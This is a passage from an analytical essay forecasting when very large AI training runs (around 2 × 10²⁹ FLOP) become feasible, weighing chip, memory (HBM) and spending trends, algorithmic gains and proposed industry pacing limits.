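Most of the recent figures are also outside estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI rates each one as probably right to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. If a run was ten times smaller than estimated, a trend line through it would reach any given size about 20 months later. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest.

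The GPT-6 Astra estimate is at least plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model's training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The GPUs were Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 of them would take about 54 days to do 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers, or 109 days on 16-bit numbers.

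Anthropic's training runs are smaller than many people assumed. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that had advanced the frontier. Each of those models therefore used less than a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

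Companies don't always train the largest model they can. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives one reason. When OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them for months, and the company also needed GPUs to answer users and run experiments. A hardware forecast can only give the earliest date for a run, because the actual date also depends on the other uses for the chips.

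### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

A training run can grow because each chip is faster, because there are more chips or because the run lasts longer. Epoch AI measured all three for the largest models released since 2018. Growth rates multiply, so it compared them by their logarithms, which add up:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
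| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |

The rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year. This is lower than the 4.2-fold growth in total computation because some models lack data for one or more of the factors. Fuller use of the chips may have brought a further gain of about 1.1-fold a year, based on the few models with figures for it.

More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they account for nearly three quarters of the growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that, by July 2026, the most expensive run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's. The largest known run was by then 25 times as large as GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold rise in cost accounts for about 70% of that growth, a similar share.

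Chip improvements, the part that roadmaps forecast, therefore account for about a quarter of past growth. The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra and shows when a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would become possible if only some of these trends continued.

| Trends that continue | Growth per year | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips, more chips and longer runs | 3.6-fold | 2030 |
| More chips and longer runs | 2.6-fold | 2032 |
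| Faster chips and more chips | 2.4-fold | 2032 |
| Faster chips | 1.4-fold | 2042 |

The run would come about a year and a half later if chips stopped improving, and more than eleven years later if companies stopped buying more chips and lengthening runs. Run length will probably stop growing first, because a developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated methods on outdated chips. Epoch AI expects this to happen in about 2027, when runs reach around nine months.

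The same calculation works for memory. With total bandwidth growing 4.1-fold a year and bandwidth per stack growing 33%, the share that comes from better stacks is:

log(1.33) / log(4.1) = 0.20

The number of stacks grew 4.1 ÷ 1.33 = 3.1-fold a year and accounted for the other 80% of the growth. The uncertainty in total growth changes better stacks' share by about a percentage point.

### What a three-year slip would cost

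Suppose HBM generations are due three years apart, as on KAIST's roadmap, and each has 1.33³ = 2.35 times the bandwidth of the one before. Suppose also that a developer plans a training run for the year the next generation is due, and that memory bandwidth alone determines the run's speed. If that generation is three years late, the developer needs 2.35 old stacks for each new one it had planned to use to finish the run in the planned time.

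If the developer's supply of stacks keeps growing 3.1-fold a year, it reaches that number after log(2.35) / log(3.1) = 0.76 years, or about nine months. If the supply cannot grow, the developer must wait three years for the new generation.

| Supply of stacks | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.1-fold a year | As planned | 9 months |
| Grows 1.9-fold a year | As planned | 16 months |
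| Cannot grow | As planned | 3 years |
| Cannot grow | Three months becomes seven | 4 months |

The 1.9-fold rate fits recent growth in chip sales better. Once supply growth falls to 33% a year, using more stacks no longer helps, because the developer would need three years to collect enough of them.

As the last row shows, the developer can also start on time with the old stacks and let the run take longer, an option that feasibility forecasts often ignore. This works for a run planned for three months, but one planned for six would take 14, well past the length at which newer chips and methods make a run wasteful.

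These delays are upper estimates for most pre-training, because arithmetic usually limits its speed. If bandwidth limited only half of the running time, the developer would need 1.68 times as many stacks, and the delay at 3.1-fold growth would be five or six months. The calculation better fits text generation in reinforcement learning.

Delays in building factories are more serious. If production of stacks fell one year behind, developers would have less than a third as many as they had planned for. With total bandwidth again growing 4.1-fold a year, they would need about ten months to catch up, which is about the same delay as a three-year slip in the technology would cause.

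### Whether memory will hold back larger runs

The pessimistic case is based on the memory shortage, since Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Makers cannot keep taking capacity from ordinary memory, and once the number of stacks grows more slowly, a late hardware generation delays large training runs by longer.

Funding could also run out. A cluster for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would cost more than $100 billion, and few companies could pay for one ten times as expensive. If budgets stop growing, progress depends on better chips, and a three-year slip in the technology would then delay larger runs by about three years. The speed at which data moves between chips also limits training efficiency for runs above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP.

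Those who expect larger runs anyway give several answers.

**Developers can take a larger share of the chips.** OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company that doubled its share would make up for most of a missing HBM generation without any increase in production. Total capacity is also growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. But only a few companies can expand their shares at once, and a developer that already has most of the chips can gain little more by taking them from others.

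**Shorter numbers need less bandwidth.** A program that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can read twice as many per second from the same memory. Memory stacks take about 2.4 years to double their bandwidth at 33% growth a year. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast already assumed that developers would switch to 8-bit training by 2030, so it includes this gain. Switching to 4-bit numbers would halve the bytes again if models still trained well, but would leave little room for further halving.

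Cerebras and Groq already make AI chips without HBM, but nearly all the AI chips sold still use it. These designs would help with the timing of a large training run only if the two companies could produce them in quantities similar to those of chips with HBM.

**Better algorithms need less computation.** Anthropic's smaller runs are good evidence for this, and OpenAI's results also support it. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so the improvement could be smaller on other text. OpenAI was also training larger models, and the effect of their size cannot be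 separated from that of better methods using the curve alone.

In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that the new training methods of 2026 were equivalent to about three times as much computation. If so, they provided a larger gain in one year than the loss from a missing HBM generation.

Better algorithms let a smaller run produce an equally capable model, but they do not make a run of fixed size happen sooner. As algorithms improve, the date of a 10²⁹ FLOP run therefore becomes less useful for predicting when any particular ability will arrive. Developers may also use the saved compute to train more capable models with runs of the same size, in which case they will still want all the memory they can buy.

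If new memory technology arrives late while the supply of memory stacks is still growing quickly, it is more likely to delay large training runs by months than by years. A late arrival would matter much more in the 2030s if spending levelled off.

Companies may also choose to delay a large run. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but warned that loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. Under such limits, a run could come years after the hardware for it was ready.
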